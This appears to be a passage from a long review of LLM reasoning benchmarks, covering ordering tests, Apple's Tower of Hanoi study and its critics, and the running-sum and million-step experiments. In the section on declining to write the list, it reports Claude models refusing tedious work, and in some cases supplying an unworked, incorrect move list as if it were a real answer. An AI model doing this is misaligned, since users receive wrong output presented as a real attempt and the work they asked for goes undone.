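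Another question is how many distinct entities there are in "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case". The answer key gives three, but all the reasoning models answered four because they counted the case. The paper presents this as a mistake caused by overthinking or overconfidence, but four seems a perfectly good answer.

The comparison with people is a pilot with 24 volunteers. Each read one sentence and answered six questions about it, and three people read each sentence. Their accuracy on plausible sentences was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at one, two, three and four levels. Madhusudan and colleagues contrast this irregular pattern with the models' steady decline. Each percentage is based on 18 answers about a single sentence, so the dip at three levels might only mean that one sentence was confusing. The pilot shows that some people can answer questions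 about such sentences, but it's far too small to show how people's accuracy changes with depth.

### Two wordings of the same problem

Jiang and Zhai made controls of this kind part of their definition of competence. A model competent at putting things in order must answer correctly at every size and in every wording that leaves the answer unchanged. Their problems describe a line of 4 to 2,048 people by listing each pair of neighbors, with the pairs in random order. The model then answers yes or no to whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Each problem also has a second version that rewords some of the statements, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy".

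They then calculated how often a model got both versions right (R), both wrong (D) and exactly one right (U):

R + D + U = 1

average accuracy = R + U/2

Accuracy on each version of the problems doesn't determine R. At 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original problems and 68.5% of the reworded ones correctly. With those scores, it could have got both versions right on anywhere from 46% of the pairs, if its errors overlapped as little as possible, to 68.5%, if they overlapped as much as possible. It actually got both right on 56.8% of the pairs, exactly one right on 32.7%, and neither on 10.5%.

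If the two answers had been statistically independent, both would have been right about 53% of the time (0.775 × 0.685). So at this size, GPT-4.1's success with one wording did little to predict its success with the other. If the model had been applying the ordering rule to some lines and failing on others because they were harder, its correct answers to the two wordings should have overlapped much more.

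Models pick their words partly at random, so some disagreement would occur even without rewording. To measure this, Jiang and Zhai sent the original problems a second time, unchanged. Over all sizes up to 1,024, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer both times on 96.4% of the problems, but gave matching answers to the two wordings on only 87.9%. Random variation therefore explains only part of the disagreement. Shuffling the statements without rewording them changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by at most 1.4 points, while also rewording all of them lowered it by a further 9 to 11 points.

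A model that answers yes to everything always gives two answers that agree but is wrong half the time, so agreement by itself isn't evidence of competence. For this reason, Jiang and Zhai count the pairs in which both answers are wrong. They found a bias toward yes when they replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right". GPT-4.1 then answered yes to 78% of the original problems, although yes was correct for only half, and its accuracy over all sizes fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. With the same change, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. A general ordering rule shouldn't depend on such words, but a model could have the rule and still make mistakes when translating the words into an order.

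### What the ordering problems measure

Jiang and Zhai point out that the questions have a shortcut that works however long the line is. The questions always concern the two people at the ends of the line, and each of those people appears in only one statement. If Amy is one of them and her statement puts her in front of Bob, she must be at the front of the line, ahead of everyone else. A model can therefore solve a problem with 1,024 names by using one statement and ignoring the other 1,022. A correct answer doesn't show that the model combined the statements. The model may also fail only because it couldn't find the one statement it needed.

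Jiang and Zhai's other set of problems hints at how much the shortcut may help. Those problems give rules such as "If a and b, then c", with made-up words in place of the letters, and ask whether a particular conclusion follows. All eight models tested, including GPT-4.1, ran without extended reasoning and scored within four points of guessing on problems with 32 rules in the original wording. GPT-4.1 scored 99.5% on lines of 32 people. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the shortcut may not explain the whole difference.

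An earlier version of the ordering test had a worse flaw. Each problem began with a list of everyone's names in the order they stood in line. A small Qwen model trained on such problems scored at least 99% on both wordings at every size up to 2,048. When the researchers shuffled the names, its scores fell to 62.3% and 66.1%. Pairing the wordings could not have exposed this shortcut, because both included the ordered list. Researchers need several kinds of control because each rules out only the shortcuts it disrupts.

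At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect on both wordings up to 1,024 names, but at 2,048 there was a 29-point gap between them. A change in where the reworded statements came from may explain some of this apparently sudden limit. In the smaller problems, they all came from one end of the line, while at 2,048 names they were scattered along it. In a separate comparison on the smaller problems, scattering them lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy without reasoning from 82.6% to 74.9%. That drop is much smaller than the 29-point gap, but the effect might be different in longer problems or with reasoning switched on. Running the 1,024-name problems at high effort with scattered rewordings would help show whether scattering contributes to the gap.

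### Success at every size

As with quus, no number of successes can establish that a model meets Jiang and Zhai's condition, though a single reliable failure refutes it. The condition's strictness is a bigger problem. Testing a model on up to 1,024 names takes 3,600 questions, from 200 pairs at each of nine sizes. A model that answered correctly 99.9% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of getting them all right (0.999^3,600). The woman who gets 90% of her ten-digit multiplications right on paper would fail a test like this, although she knows how to multiply. Jiang and Zhai take their distinction from Chomsky, but he set slips and memory limits aside, while their condition counts them all. It is a reasonable standard for reliability, which may matter more to a buyer than competence.

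Token limits cause failures under this condition too. Jiang and Zhai gave Qwen3.5-27B 24,000 tokens to reason. Among the answers it finished, 100% were correct on the original problems and 99.6% on the reworded ones. With unfinished answers counted as wrong, the scores were 87.0% and 79.1%. Nearly all of the failures were therefore unfinished answers, and a higher token limit might have removed them. Jiang and Zhai rightly report both sets of figures, because a forecaster who saw only the second would underestimate what the model could do with more tokens.

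A fairer condition would fix the token budget for each size in advance, allow a stated rate of slips and count unfinished answers separately. It would also be based on the whole curve rather than on the size where a model first drops below some threshold. Jiang and Zhai estimated that if they repeated an earlier version of their test on GPT-5, the size at which agreement between its answers first fell below 85% would be the same only about half the time.

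Even with those changes, a drop at some size might only mean that the problems have outgrown those the model saw in training. Outsiders don't know what lengths GPT-5.4 or Claude trained on, but researchers can control this in small models they train themselves. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes models trained to evaluate expressions whose worked solutions stayed below a set length or depth. One kind wrote the whole solution as a single chain of thought, while a recursive kind worked on each subproblem separately. Both were almost perfect on new problems within the training range.

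Beyond that range, the chain-of-thought model got sharply worse as solutions grew longer and steadily worse as they grew deeper. The recursive model stayed accurate at greater depths and at most of the greater lengths. It declined only on the longest solutions, where some subproblems were longer than any in training. The rule for evaluating expressions was the same throughout. The chain-of-thought model's learning was tied to the solution lengths it saw in training, which makes it more like the engineer's device F* than F.

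## The dispute over Tower of Hanoi and reasoning models

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published a test of this kind, which drew newspaper coverage. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that reasoning models solved small puzzles, did worse on larger ones and almost never succeeded beyond a certain size, although the rules stayed the same. The researchers concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities", in effect that they lack a general procedure. Critics soon replied that the models had reached their output limits, had cut their answers short instead of listing thousands of moves, or had been given puzzles with no solution.

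### Four puzzles at growing sizes

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one gap, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other color | (n + 1)^2 − 1 |
| River Crossing | Get n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat; no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Roughly proportional to n |
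| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

The researchers mostly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a long chain of thought, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They analyzed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move. It accepted any legal route to the goal, however long, but a single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

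On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or close to it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks.

Two more results seemed to rule out the explanation that the models failed only because they ran out of tokens. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed they began to write shorter ones, leaving much of their token budget unused. This effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. The researchers also put a solution algorithm into the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

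An unclear prompt may partly explain the results on easy puzzles. The researchers print one chain of thought in which Claude solved the two-disk tower and then repeatedly went over the same three moves, which they present as wasted effort. But Claude also wrote several times that the description of the goal seemed to contain a typo, because it appeared to put only disk 1 on the target peg. An unclear prompt could lead a careful person to recheck their answer in the same way.

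### How long the answers are

In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen (2025) counted about ten tokens per move in the format Apple required.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A budget of 64,000 tokens can fit the full list of moves for 12 disks but not for 13. The first version of Apple's paper included towers of more than 12 disks, which every model was bound to fail regardless of its competence. The revised version leaves them out.

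Even 12 disks may have been too many for the output limit. Models were prompted to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their chain of thought. A model that wrote the 12-disk list once while thinking and once as its answer would need 81,900 tokens. The limit has room for 25 copies of the eight-disk list, however, so it can explain failures on the tallest towers but not the collapse at seven or eight disks.

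In the first version, Lawsen claimed that the token limit could explain where the models began to fail. He assumed that models rewrite the whole list so far after every move, so that a solution of M moves takes 10 + 20 + ... + 10M = 5M(M + 1) tokens. Six disks then take 20,160 tokens and seven take 81,280, which puts the limit almost exactly where failures began. This would have been strong support for a resource explanation, which should predict where failures start. But commenters pointed out that models go straight to the final list on large towers. Lawsen corrected the estimate to 12 or 13 disks and acknowledged that most models collapse well before that.

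The first version of the comment listed "C. Opus" as an author (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models*, 2025). This was Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, which did most of the writing. According to the news site The Decoder, Lawsen later said that the comment was a joke filled with errors. He explained that he had intended "obvious satire" and realized he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that real conference submissions are often about as bad (quoted in Kellogg, 2025).

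In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus emphasized that Lawsen's reply was a joke. Marcus, who has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do badly on problems unlike those in their training, held that Apple's conclusion "still looks to be basically correct". Lawsen's complaint about River Crossing was nevertheless right, though his first token estimate was wrong.

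Apple's reply to the objection about length relies on where the errors occur. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks around move 100 of 1,023. Running out of room at the end of a list can't cause a mistake near its beginning. But such a mistake could still be a slip or the result of writing the list without much care.

Other critics blamed the random choice of tokens, which can cause an error at many points in a long list of moves. Apple therefore reran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness, so that it always chose the most probable token. The model then collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random choices it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk towers and collapsed at nine.

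In Blocks World the change was much larger. With random picks, DeepSeek-R1 solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles and collapsed only at 30 blocks, but without them it collapsed at four. The researchers say removing random picks "does not change the collapse", which is hard to reconcile with a shift from 30 blocks to 4. They are right that random picks didn't cause the failures, since accuracy didn't improve without them. But the most probable token can be wrong, so this experiment doesn't rule out slips.

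### Declining to write the list

Lawrence Chan of METR, which measures what AI models can do, repeated the Tower of Hanoi test and read the answers. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens to do by hand. It gave the correct algorithm, then an incorrect list of moves in the required format, without showing its work. The newer Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to try, and called the ten-disk version tedious and error-prone. Lawsen cites another replication in which a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long".

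This explains the shrinking chains of thought better than a built-in limit on reasoning does, because a model that decides not to work through a thousand moves has little to write. Chan, quoted in The Decoder, called this behavior "if anything, evidence of good judgment", because someone who knows a task is too long to do reliably by hand should look for another way. Whether it is good judgment depends on what the user wanted. A user who needed the list would have received a wrong one, and Claude would have served them better by stopping after the explanation.

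Chan's observation also weakens Apple's argument from early errors, at least for towers of nine or more disks. If Claude wrote those lists without working through the moves, the position of the first mistake is weak evidence of how far it could have followed the method. The observation may also explain why Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. This result puzzled the Apple researchers, who took it as a sign that the model applies its method inconsistently. A model that puts less effort into a list it predicts it will get wrong could produce the same pattern.

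The researchers filtered out answers that ignored the required format. That would remove a plain refusal, but not the kind of answer Chan saw, in which Claude declined to do the work and then supplied a list of moves anyway. A program that checks only the moves can't distinguish such a list from a serious attempt. Reading a sample of the answers at each puzzle size would have revealed the difference.

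Declining doesn't explain every failure either, since Chan saw it from nine disks up and the models Apple tested were already failing at seven and eight. A direct test would be to tell the model to work through every move, however tedious, and see whether its accuracy at nine disks improves.

### A river that nobody can cross

Apple's River Crossing puzzles used a two-person boat when there were up to three pairs of people and a three-person boat when there were more. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

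An actor may be on a bank with agents only if her own agent is there too. So whenever there are agents on both banks, each actor must be on the same bank as her own agent.

With six pairs, a boat that holds three can't carry all the agents at once, so at some point there must be agents on both banks. The crossing that first divides them carries at most three agents, which leaves at most three pairs on the far bank, along with the boat. While the agents are divided, every crossing has to carry complete pairs, and the boat has room for only one. One pair brings the boat back, leaving at most two on the far bank, and then another pair crosses. This repeats, so the far bank never has more than three pairs.

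To end this stage, all the agents still on the near bank have to cross together, so no more than three can be waiting there. But whenever the boat is on the near bank, at most two pairs are across and at least four agents are waiting. With five pairs, only three agents need to be waiting, and the puzzle has a solution. A boat that holds four removes the difficulty, because two pairs can cross and one can bring the boat back, so each round trip moves one pair across.

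Apple scored every answer to the impossible puzzles as a failure. Lawsen wrote that models got zero for recognizing that the puzzles had no solution, though he gave no example of a model that recognized this. Whether or not any model did, failures on those puzzles are not evidence about whether models can reason.

The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It says that larger puzzles need a boat that holds four, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure", but it never plainly states that the earlier puzzles were unsolvable. The version at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025 lists the replies to critics in its appendix and words a few claims more cautiously, but *The Illusion of Thinking* kept its title and main conclusion.

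Apple argues that the impossible puzzles made little difference because the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings to solve. This is a good defense for the models Apple tested, since neither the output limit nor tedium can explain a failure on 11 moves. The researchers suspected that River Crossing was rarer than the Tower of Hanoi in the models' training data, but Chan easily found solutions for three pairs, including on Wikipedia.

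Chan also noticed that the models seemed to do much better when the prompt called the puzzle by a familiar name, such as "missionaries and cannibals", than when it described actors and agents. Sometimes the final answer was right even though the chain of thought had failed. The name does not change the rules, so we would expect this from a model that remembers a published solution. He gave no figures, and a proper comparison would need many attempts with each name. Still, his observation is better evidence that the models lack a procedure for solving the puzzle than most of what Apple reported about large puzzles.

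In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, with ten attempts at each setting. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where one more pair would make the puzzle impossible and there is hardly any choice in the order of crossings.

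Getting one hundred pairs across is easier than it sounds, because a solver can repeat the same two steps with different names. Two pairs cross and one returns each time, for a total of 197 crossings. Even so, Gemini kept track of its place while writing out about as many moves as an eight-disk tower requires. The number of moves alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a general inability to produce long answers wouldn't explain the failures on the tower.

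Lawsen made a related complaint about Blocks World, quoting a prompt that asked for the "minimum sequence of moves" although the checker accepted any legal solution. Finding a shortest solution can be far harder than finding some solution, so a model that followed the instruction might have done extra work to meet a requirement that the checker didn't test. The prompt printed in Apple's revised version asks only for "the sequence of moves".

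### A program in place of a list

If models fail because the list of moves is too long, a tester can ask for a shorter answer. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the list would take more than 300,000. He gives no success rates, and says in a footnote that he couldn't afford enough trials for a strong statistical test.

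The small sample matters less than what the task measures. The standard program is a few lines long and is the same for 15 disks as for three, so asking for 15 makes the task no harder. It is also a common textbook example, so a model could have reproduced it from memory.

A correct program works for every number of disks, so a model that writes one has still learned more than a collection of move lists for small towers. If competence includes the ability to state a general method, these models had it for the Tower of Hanoi. The program doesn't show whether a model can apply the method itself, move after move, or find a method for a puzzle it hasn't seen. Similarly, the woman with the pencil might recite the steps of long multiplication perfectly and still lose her place in the second row of digits.

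The tester could learn more by scattering the disks over all three pegs at the start, adding a rule that no published version has, and asking for a program that handles any number of disks. Running the program would show whether the model had worked out a method, and the answer would still be short.

Apple's researchers deliberately excluded programs. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software can do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. This is a fair reason to test models without tools, but a teacher who saw a student set up the integral correctly and then make a mistake on the thirtieth line wouldn't conclude that the student didn't know how to integrate.

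They also ask how anyone can expect a model to write complex code if it can't reliably carry out steps in sequence. Lawsen's test suggests part of the answer, since models of the same generation wrote a correct program for a tower whose moves they couldn't list. People can also have one ability without the other. Chan admitted that he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake and would write a script instead.

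Chan and the Apple researchers are partly asking different questions. Chan asked why anyone should judge the language model alone when ordinary chatbots can run programs. He is right to count the program as success if the goal is to forecast what a chatbot with tools will do. But no program can take over some kinds of work, such as keeping track of a long negotiation. Forecasts about that work have to rely on what the model can do in its own text, and the 15-disk program doesn't help predict that.

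### Following an algorithm from the prompt

The Apple researchers were surprised that giving the models the algorithm didn't help, because carrying out a known method should take much less work than finding one. Chan argues that the models had already learned the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, so the prompt added nothing new, and that the difficulty was in carrying out hundreds of steps in a row.

If so, the result counts against the idea that the models didn't know what to do. A person who fails at long multiplication because she never learned the method should improve when someone writes it out for her. The models didn't improve, so either they already had the method or they couldn't follow one. In either case the problem is execution, and the researchers describe a limit on carrying out steps consistently.

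To answer the objection that the Tower of Hanoi is too familiar, Apple repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which models are less likely to have memorized. Giving models the algorithm again made no meaningful difference. But the example algorithm in the appendix is a search that tries every possible move and backs up whenever it gets stuck, which happens easily. With two checkers on each side, sliding both red checkers one space to the right leaves no legal move. A solver with these instructions still has to find the solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models can follow a method that specifies each step.

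Later work used better instructions. *LEAD* (2026) gave models the optimal strategy for both puzzles and had them write down the position after every move, so that choosing a wrong move could be distinguished from recording its result wrongly. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a ten-disk tower with an explicit rule for which disk to move and shuffled disk labels, which made memorized move lists useless. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves to be listed grew, so a clear algorithm doesn't make long solutions reliable.

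### A few moves at a time

Asking for a few moves at a time should remove both the output limit and the reason to decline. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro this way on towers of three to ten disks, with ten attempts at each size. Each request gave the current position of the disks and asked for a fixed number of further moves. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks up.

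This is the best evidence in the dispute that something other than the length of the answer contributed to the failures, because writing out a handful of moves is not tedious and comes nowhere near a token limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the failures came partly from limits in the model's reasoning.

However, their method added a difficulty. Someone who alternates between moving the smallest disk and making the only other legal move needs to know which she did last. If she sees only a half-finished tower, she has to work that out from the positions of all the disks, and a mistake sends her backward. A fairer version would also tell the model the previous move. Other researchers have since completed a solution of more than a million moves by dividing the work into single steps, so a model that works in small pieces need not fail at eight disks.

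The researchers also found that Gemini used fewer tokens per request on the towers it couldn't solve, which they interpret as the model recognizing that the task was beyond it. But each attempt ended at its first mistake, so the averages for tall towers may come mostly from requests near the start of the puzzle. The researchers don't show that those requests need as much thought as later ones.

They then had two copies of the model take turns, with a shared record of the moves. The pair did worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most attempts the copies made no illegal moves, but they moved disks back and forth indefinitely without getting closer to the goal. They evidently knew the rules, but in this arrangement they didn't stick to any plan for solving the puzzle.

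Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, went further and used a program to keep track of the disks. The standard versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved one disk at a time through the program, which blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after each legal one. The models could also see all their earlier moves. If they had failed because they lost track of the disks, this should have helped a great deal.

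Instead, the models failed on smaller towers than when they wrote the whole solution at once. Like the two copies of Gemini, they got stuck in loops. At eight disks, about 40% of the time, they repeated a continuation they had already tried. With more disks, their choices became less like a perfect player's and also less like random ones, which suggests that the models were following patterns that didn't work.

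Anyone who follows the alternating rule correctly never returns to an earlier position before solving the puzzle. The loops are therefore evidence that these models weren't following the rule, at least in this setup. Su and colleagues suggest that a model can draw on memorized solutions when it writes the whole solution at once, but not when it moves step by step. If they are right, some of the success on small towers wasn't evidence of a general method.

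Their experiment has two serious weaknesses. They ran each test only once, so the exact size at which a model failed could easily change on another run. They also didn't connect the reasoning versions to the program, so the result is weak evidence about models that work out their next move in a long chain of thought. In addition, they repeat the mistaken token estimate from Lawsen's first version, which would put the limit for 64,000 tokens at seven or eight disks. None of their own models' answers was cut off, even with a budget of 30,000 tokens.

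### What newer models do

Some of Apple's results do not hold for newer models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds on Blocks World. According to summaries of its thinking, the model works out which blocks sit on top of the ones it needs and removes them in order. Its use of thinking tokens grows in proportion to the length of the plan, as it should if the model is carrying out a method. Apple had found the opposite, a decline in token use that it took for a basic limit on reasoning models.

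*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini solved 73% of Tower of Hanoi instances on its own and 91% with a method that uses several agents and a formal language for planning problems. A small model released after Apple's study can therefore solve many of these puzzles without help. Both figures are averages over towers of different heights, so they don't show at what height the model begins to fail.

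Models can still collapse when they work without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports results for two 2026 models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, on a different task with adjustable depth. Without tools, Sol solved all ten problems at depth 15 and Opus solved six, but at depth 127 each solved only 3 of 100. When they could write and run code, Sol solved all 50 problems at depth 127 and Opus solved 49.

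Every request without tools at that depth returned a complete answer, so failed requests can't explain the low scores. But a model can give a complete answer even after it gives up on the working, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with the nine-disk tower, and checking for this requires reading what the models wrote.

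## Experiments that remove one burden at a time

To solve the Tower of Hanoi, a player has to find a strategy, keep track of the disks, remember the last move and write out every move correctly. A failure on the whole puzzle doesn't show which of these went wrong. A researcher can find out by doing one of these tasks for the model, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the model succeeds. Su and colleagues tried this by having a program keep track of the disks, but they also made the models give one move at a time, so they changed two things at once.

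Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, used the method more systematically, with three simple games they wrote. In the first, a model deletes unwanted items from a list by giving each item's position, and the positions shift after every deletion. In the second, it searches a branching tree for a hidden value, and in the third, it crosses a grid with holes in it. A program can work out the best move at any point in these games, so the researchers could add a hint about the next step, an exact description of the current state of the game, or both. Once they had supplied that description, they could also delete the record of earlier moves.

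The most effective kind of help varied by game. Deleting the record helped most in the list game, and supplying the position helped most in the tree game. In the grid game, the hint improved results and deleting the record made them worse. Across the three games, deleting the record helped Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights but harmed those with 14 and 32 billion. An old record can distract a model, but it also contains information, such as where the model has just come from, and larger models may be better at using that information.

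If a model has two problems, each enough to make it fail, fixing only one won't make it succeed, so Rakhsha and colleagues also tried the kinds of help in combination. Even when help works, it can be unclear why the model was failing. A hint about the next step would help both a model that can't plan and one that makes a good plan but then loses track of it.

### A running sum with nothing to plan

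Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the need for both planning and outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The researchers chose one word on each turn, so the model never had to decide what to do next. It had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7.

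The experiment tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models (Gemma is Google's family of open models), which were told to give the total without any working. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model that was 99% accurate on every turn would have a better than 50% chance of getting through 68.

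The first turn is easier than the rest, though, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. On later turns it has to look up a number and add it to the total in one go. Sinha and colleagues therefore tested the parts separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and it was lower still on the full task, which combines the lookup with the running total.

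The ban on written working probably contributed. Many of Qwen3-8B's formatting errors were written-out calculations, such as "39 + 51 = 90", where only the total belonged.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in the Apple study also knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. The running-sum experiment shows that a model can fail at a long task even when it has been given the plan and all the facts it needs. Execution errors are therefore a plausible explanation for the Tower of Hanoi failures, but the experiment doesn't prove that they were the cause, because the Apple models had a different task and could write as they worked.

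### The effect of earlier mistakes

The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. One possible reason is that models handle long texts less well. Another is that a model learns in training to continue a text in the way it began, so earlier wrong answers make another more likely. These two causes are hard to separate in an ordinary run because a longer conversation usually contains more mistakes.

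Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of conversation length from the effect of the model's own mistakes. They replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They varied only that fraction and kept the length the same. If every earlier answer is correct and the model still does worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, its own mistakes can't be the cause. Length is then the most likely cause, although the totals have also grown to several hundred by that point, which makes the additions slightly harder.

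Both causes were real. Larger models coped better with length, and models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the record of earlier turns contained no mistakes. But they did steadily worse as the share of planted mistakes rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It means a model can fail late in a task because of an early mistake, even if the later steps are no harder.

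If the record of earlier turns causes errors, removing it should help. Gemma 3 12B did continue for longer when the software kept only the most recent turns. This method suits the running sum, where only the last total matters, but it would fail on a task that depends on much earlier turns. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well. The Gemma models improved at first but used up their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 models often made new mistakes while checking.

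The researchers also read annotated records of failures on three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning. This is much weaker evidence than the results from planted mistakes, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be misunderstanding the task in the same way each time rather than copying its earlier behavior.

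### What written working changed

Qwen3 models trained to think before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues looked at what these models wrote and found no references to earlier answers.

A chain of thought doesn't always give this protection. Gemma 3 models, which wrote out their working only because the prompt told them to, still did worse after planted mistakes. But training wasn't the only difference between them and the Qwen3 models. The software removed the Qwen3 models' thinking from earlier turns, while the Gemma models' working stayed in the record with the planted errors. Training, the cleaner record or both may have protected the Qwen3 models.

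Written working had a clearer effect on how much a model could do in a single turn. Here the researchers named many words at once and searched for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, none of the models they tested managed more than six words. With it, the reasoning models reached these lengths:

| Model | Words added in one turn |
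|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If slips are independent, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one slip in every 9,750 words. The figures are rough because each rests on only 20 to 50 trials, and newer models have replaced all four. These models were also trained to reason, so the contrast with six words reflects training as well as room to write out steps. But models without that training also handled much longer lists when a prompt told them to work step by step. Their weights were unchanged, so their earlier failures weren't due to lacking a way to add numbers.

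Adding a list of numbers is a relatively easy test, because a model can add them in any order and the problem is in TC0. Sinha and colleagues therefore also asked models to multiply chains of small matrices (square tables of four numbers), a problem that probably isn't in TC0. The models couldn't reliably multiply even two matrices without writing out their working, but did substantially better when they wrote it out.

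### A million moves, one call at a time

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, removed nearly every burden at once. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI, chose the moves.

Every move came from new calls to the model, which had no record of the earlier work. Each call contained the rules, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It also explained, in two sentences, the familiar strategy of alternating between moving the smallest disk clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model returned one move and the resulting position, and software passed both to the next step.

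For each move, the system called the model repeatedly until one answer was ahead of every other by a set number of votes, k. Suppose that each call gives the right answer with probability p and, as the worst case, that all wrong answers agree with one another. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k. If w of its votes are wrong, then w + k are right, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now switch every vote. This gives a series that ends with the wrong answer ahead by k, and its probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). Whatever w is, the odds between the two are p^k to (1 − p)^k. The right answer therefore wins with probability

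p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Raising this probability to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a flawless solution. The table shows the results when each call is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
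| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

When a model gets 99% of moves right, each additional vote in the required lead makes a wrong move about 99 times rarer but adds only about one call per move. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was lower, roughly one in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough. The whole solution took more than three million calls.

The formula works only if mistakes are independent, and it nearly failed at a few steps. At step 10,241, the third peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. In several calls, the model read the stack upside down, took disk 14 to be on top and moved disk 13 onto it. The right answer won only after 18 votes. To reduce such repeated mistakes, the system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than about 750 tokens, because long answers were often confused and had an error rate of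 around 10%.

Voting helped very little when Sinha and colleagues tried it on the running sum. Their model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, so it may have been wrong too often, or repeated the same mistakes too often, for a vote to correct it. GPT-4.1-mini, by contrast, wrote out its reasoning before each move.

### What the million-step system received

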